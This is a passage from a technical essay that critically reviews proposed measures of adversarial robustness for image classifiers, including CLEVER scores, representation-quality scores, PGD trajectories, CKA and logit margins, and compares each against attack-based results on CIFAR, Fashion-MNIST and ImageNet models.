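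CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which the theory allows. If the ramps are narrow enough, CLEVER's gradient samples still miss them. He also pointed out that numerical rounding can turn small gradients into zeros, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. He tested no trained network, but his constructed example is enough to show that sampling gradients doesn't avoid gradient masking.

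Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that an evaluator who knows about the staircase can use BPDA to calculate gradients as if it weren't there. They tested this on an ImageNet network with either of two masking steps added, JPEG compression or a reduction to eight brightness levels per colour. With the runner-up class as the target, the average CLEVER score was 0.142 without either step, 0.115 with JPEG and 0.102 with fewer levels, so neither step inflated the score.

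This answers Goodfellow's example but makes CLEVER much less appealing. Weng and colleagues had presented it as independent of any attack. Now the evaluator has to find the step that masks the gradients and choose a substitute for it, as someone designing an adaptive attack would, so an evaluator who can do this could also run the attack.

### Scoring a network on a class it has never seen

In *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019) start from the idea that a network with good features should respond sensibly to unfamiliar things, as a child might describe a panda as a bear with a zebra's colours. They trained networks on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, showed them pictures from the missing class, and repeated this for every class.

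The cluster score measures the spread of the outputs for the unseen class around their average. The amalgam score measures the difference between these outputs and those of a network trained on all ten classes. Lower is better for both. The table shows how many of eight network designs improved with each defence.

| Defence | Better cluster score | Better amalgam score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
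| Spatial smoothing | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Label smoothing | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Thermometer encoding | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Training with Gaussian noise | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Kotyan and colleagues conclude that defences generally improve a network's representation, and take this as evidence that representation quality and robustness are linked. But they attacked only undefended networks, so they assumed that the defences work, and at least three don't. Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 0%. Olivier and Raj found 0% accuracy under attack for feature squeezing and spatial smoothing, although an evaluator who trusted the representation scores would have approved both.

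The improvement from feature squeezing may not be real. For one network, a WideResNet, the amalgam score averaged 660.0 across the ten classes without the defence, with a standard deviation of 3.6. With feature squeezing, the average fell to 594.2 and the standard deviation rose to 196.6. Nine unchanged scores and one near zero would give almost exactly these figures, so the lower average looks more like the result of a failed run than of a better representation. Most of the other networks show the same pattern.

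Kotyan and colleagues also report strong correlations between their two scores and the size of the changes that attacks made to each class. The scores mostly correlate in opposite directions. For DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change, the correlation with the amalgam score was between 0.78 and 0.96 for seven of the eight CIFAR-10 networks. A high amalgam score is supposed to indicate a worse representation, so the classes that scored worse tended to be harder to fool. The cluster score's correlations with DeepFool had the expected sign but were weaker, from −0.10 to −0.68. Each of these CIFAR-10 correlations is based on only ten classes.

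### Following PGD step by step

Another group of measures describes the path an attack takes. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing, and attacked them with 20-step PGD. Attack budgets are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | No attack | Budget of 0.1 | Budget of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
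| Adversarial, budget of 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget of 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, Durgule recorded the loss at every step, the angle between successive gradients, and the step at which the model first gave a wrong answer. The average loss followed nearly the same path in both adversarially trained models and ended at 0.388 in one and 0.440 in the other. Because the two models' accuracy differed by nearly 60 percentage points, Durgule concludes that loss paths don't reliably measure robustness.

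However, the 60-point gap occurs at a budget of 0.2, while the reported loss paths were measured at 0.1. At 0.1 the models' accuracies are only 2.3 points apart, so we would expect similar losses. A fair test would compare the loss paths at 0.2. The MNIST displacement study similarly compared accuracy and geometry under different attacks.

The gradient results support the paper's title better. Durgule measured how well successive gradients align, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2. Anyone using steady gradients as a sign of robustness would have picked the model that almost completely fails at the larger budget. This shows that steady gradients aren't necessary for robustness, but two defended models are too few to show that gradient steadiness and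 robustness are unrelated.

Durgule found that steps to failure separated the models best. This is unsurprising, because steps to failure is robust accuracy measured over the course of an attack. If an image counts as broken once any step succeeds, the share of images unbroken after t steps is the accuracy under a t-step attack, so it can't be used to predict that accuracy. For example, suppose that two of five images first fail at step 1, one at step 4 and one at step 12, and the last never fails. Accuracy is then 60% after one step, 40% after four and 20% after twelve.

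The step at which the model fails also depends on the attacker's settings. Durgule's PGD moved each pixel by a quarter of the budget per step, and smaller steps would delay many failures without any change to the model. Recording the step of each failure is still useful for checking an attack, because failures as late as step 19 are a sign that the attack stopped too early.

### Movement alongside the boundary

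Displacement can mislead, as a small example shows. Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two units, and the network classifies an image as "dog" if the first unit is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The boundary is a vertical line through zero. A picture of a dog starts at (1, 0).

| Attack moves the picture to | Distance moved | Distance from the boundary | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | 10 | 1 | Dog |
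| (−0.1, 0) | 1.1 | 0.1 | Cat |

The longer movement is harmless because it runs parallel to the boundary. In the last layer, a movement δ changes the lead of one class over another by w · δ, where w is the difference between the two classes' weights, so only the part of δ that points along w affects the lead. If w is (2, 0) and the lead is 2, moving by (0, 10) leaves the lead at 2, and moving by (−1.1, 0) lowers it by 2.2, to −0.2.

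An evaluator can therefore measure the harmful part of the movement from the output scores alone, as the drop in the correct class's lead. In earlier layers, a long movement that starts parallel to the decision boundary may still reach it, because later layers bend the boundary. Displacement in these earlier layers could therefore provide information that the scores don't, but someone would have to show that it predicts later failures.

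CKA has the same difficulty. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when some points in a representation move together in one direction. For example, suppose two cats are at (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), two dogs are at (1, −1) and (1, 1), and both dogs move up by 10. The same vertical boundary separates the classes with the same margins, but CKA between the old and new positions falls from 1 to 0.71.

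They prove that as the distance moved grows without limit, linear CKA approaches:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x \rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{d_{PR}}$$

Here ρ is the share of points in S, the group that does not move, x̄_S is the average position of S measured from the centre of all the points, the denominator is the points' average squared distance from that centre, and d_PR is the participation ratio. In the example, these terms give 1 × 1/2 × √2, or about 0.71.

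A single outlier can lower CKA far more. The formula also applies when all the points but one move together, which CKA can't distinguish from moving that one point. With 1,000 images, a participation ratio of 16 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the centre, CKA would fall to about 4/999, or 0.004. An attack that moved one image's representation far away and left the other 999 unchanged could therefore look like a total collapse.

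Davari and colleagues also devised a procedure that raises or lowers CKA while leaving a network's behaviour almost unchanged. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they could give several layers CKA values chosen in advance. Conversely, CKA can stay high when a representation loses useful information. Davari and colleagues cite research in which removing low-variance directions from a representation barely changed CKA but made a simple classifier trained on what remained much less accurate.

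Small samples can also inflate CKA. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that CKA between two unrelated random representations can approach 1 when a layer has many more units than there are samples. Random points in many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so any two sets of them have nearly the same pattern of distances. Comparing clean and attacked versions of 200 images in a layer with thousands of units could therefore give a high CKA whatever the attack did. A debiased version of CKA corrects this error but is still sensitive to harmless movement.

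Even a correctly calculated value is hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with model stitching, in which researchers join the front of one network to the back of another and test whether the combination still works. One version of CKA sometimes gave considerably different results from stitching.

### The gap between output scores

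The best evidence for a predictive measure concerns the logit margin, the gap between a network's two highest class scores. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) asked whether this margin indicates how much an attacker must change an input to alter the network's prediction. Calculating the margin takes one pass through the network and no attack.

A model is margin-consistent if ranking images by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the decision boundary. A model provably has this property exactly when, for every attack budget, some cut-off on the logit margin perfectly separates the images whose classification an attacker can change from the rest.

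In the last layer, an image's distance to the boundary between two classes is the difference between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If that length is about the same for every pair of classes, the logit margin is proportional to the distance to the nearest boundary. For the margin to rank images by their distance to the boundary in input space, the earlier layers must also preserve the order of those distances. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks roughly do so.

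They tested 32 adversarially trained models, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. To estimate the real distances, they ran FAB, the minimum-norm attack from AutoAttack, on 10,000 test images. For 30 of the models, the Kendall correlation between logit margin and distance was between 0.68 and 0.85, so both put 84% to 93% of image pairs in the same order.

The logit margin was also good at finding images whose classification an attacker could change within 8/255. With a cut-off set to catch 95% of these images, it wrongly flagged between 12% and 33% of the safe ones in the same 30 models. The distances seem sound, since the robust accuracy they imply differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

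The other two models had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43, and the same cut-off rule wrongly flagged about 83% of their safe images. Both came from training methods designed to directly increase the distance to the boundary. One had 63.9% robust accuracy, the third-highest of the CIFAR-10 models, so a good defence can have an uninformative logit margin.

Ngnawé and colleagues partly fixed the problem in these two models by training a small extra network that uses the last layer's representation to predict the distance. The correlations rose from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62. The extra network was trained on 5,000 images whose distances had already been measured with an attack, so this method still depends on attacks.

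Margin consistency lets an evaluator rank images within a model, but not rank defences. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten would make every logit margin ten times larger without making any image safer. The correlation was also no stronger in models with higher robust accuracy. An evaluator could use the logit margin to decide which images to attack first, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that attacking a small subset was enough to estimate a margin-consistent model's robust accuracy.

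The evaluator still has to attack a new model to find out whether it is margin-consistent, and gradient masking could make that test unreliable. The attacked images in this study had small logit margins, but they were made with FAB, which stops close to the boundary, where margins are small by definition. An attacker could push an image further past the boundary to produce a wrong answer with a large logit margin, which a check for small margins would miss.

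### Resemblance to human vision and other comparisons between models

A measure can help choose between defences only if it works across models. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested whether image classifiers that resemble biological vision are harder to fool. They compared the accuracy of 144 models under AutoAttack with the models' scores on 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from the visual cortex, some compare its mistakes with people's, and others measure how well it handles distorted images.

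| Benchmarks averaged | Variation explained at 0.25/255 | Variation explained at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the visual cortex | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Performance on visual tasks | 19.4% | 2.3% |

None of the relationships was statistically significant at a budget of 1/255, and even that is only a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet. Average resemblance to human vision is therefore a poor predictor of robustness.

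Hoak and colleagues found stronger relationships for some individual benchmarks, particularly those that measure how a model responds to texture or whether it recognises objects by shape. These may be worth pursuing, but with 105 benchmarks and three budgets, some correlations would look strong by chance, so the benchmarks would still need to predict the robustness of a new set of models. Some of the 144 models also had adversarial training, which could make a model both more robust and more reliant on shape, without either causing the other.

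The study also left out models on which AutoAttack couldn't run properly because their gradients were masked or altered. These included all seven VOne models, whose first stage imitates the visual cortex. Hoak and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the robustness of these models. Such models are an important test for a geometric measure because the standard attack can't reliably show whether they are robust.

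Other researchers report closer relationships. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that robustness falls almost linearly as a model's effective dimensionality, a measure of its complexity, rises. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, slightly changed the weights of adversarially trained networks and measured how much the loss on attacked images rose. Networks whose loss rose less tended to keep more of their robustness on new images. But this measure is calculated on attacked images, so a weak attack could distort it.

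Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained over 1,300 CIFAR-10 models to compare many such measures, because earlier comparisons had often used too few models or training methods to be reliable. They also checked their findings on more than 100 models from RobustBench. They wanted to predict the robust generalisation gap, which is how much less accurate a model is under attack on new images than on its training images. A smaller gap does not always mean a more robust model. A model with 90% accuracy under attack on training images and 50% on new ones has a gap of 40 points, but it is more robust than a model with 35% on both, which has no gap.
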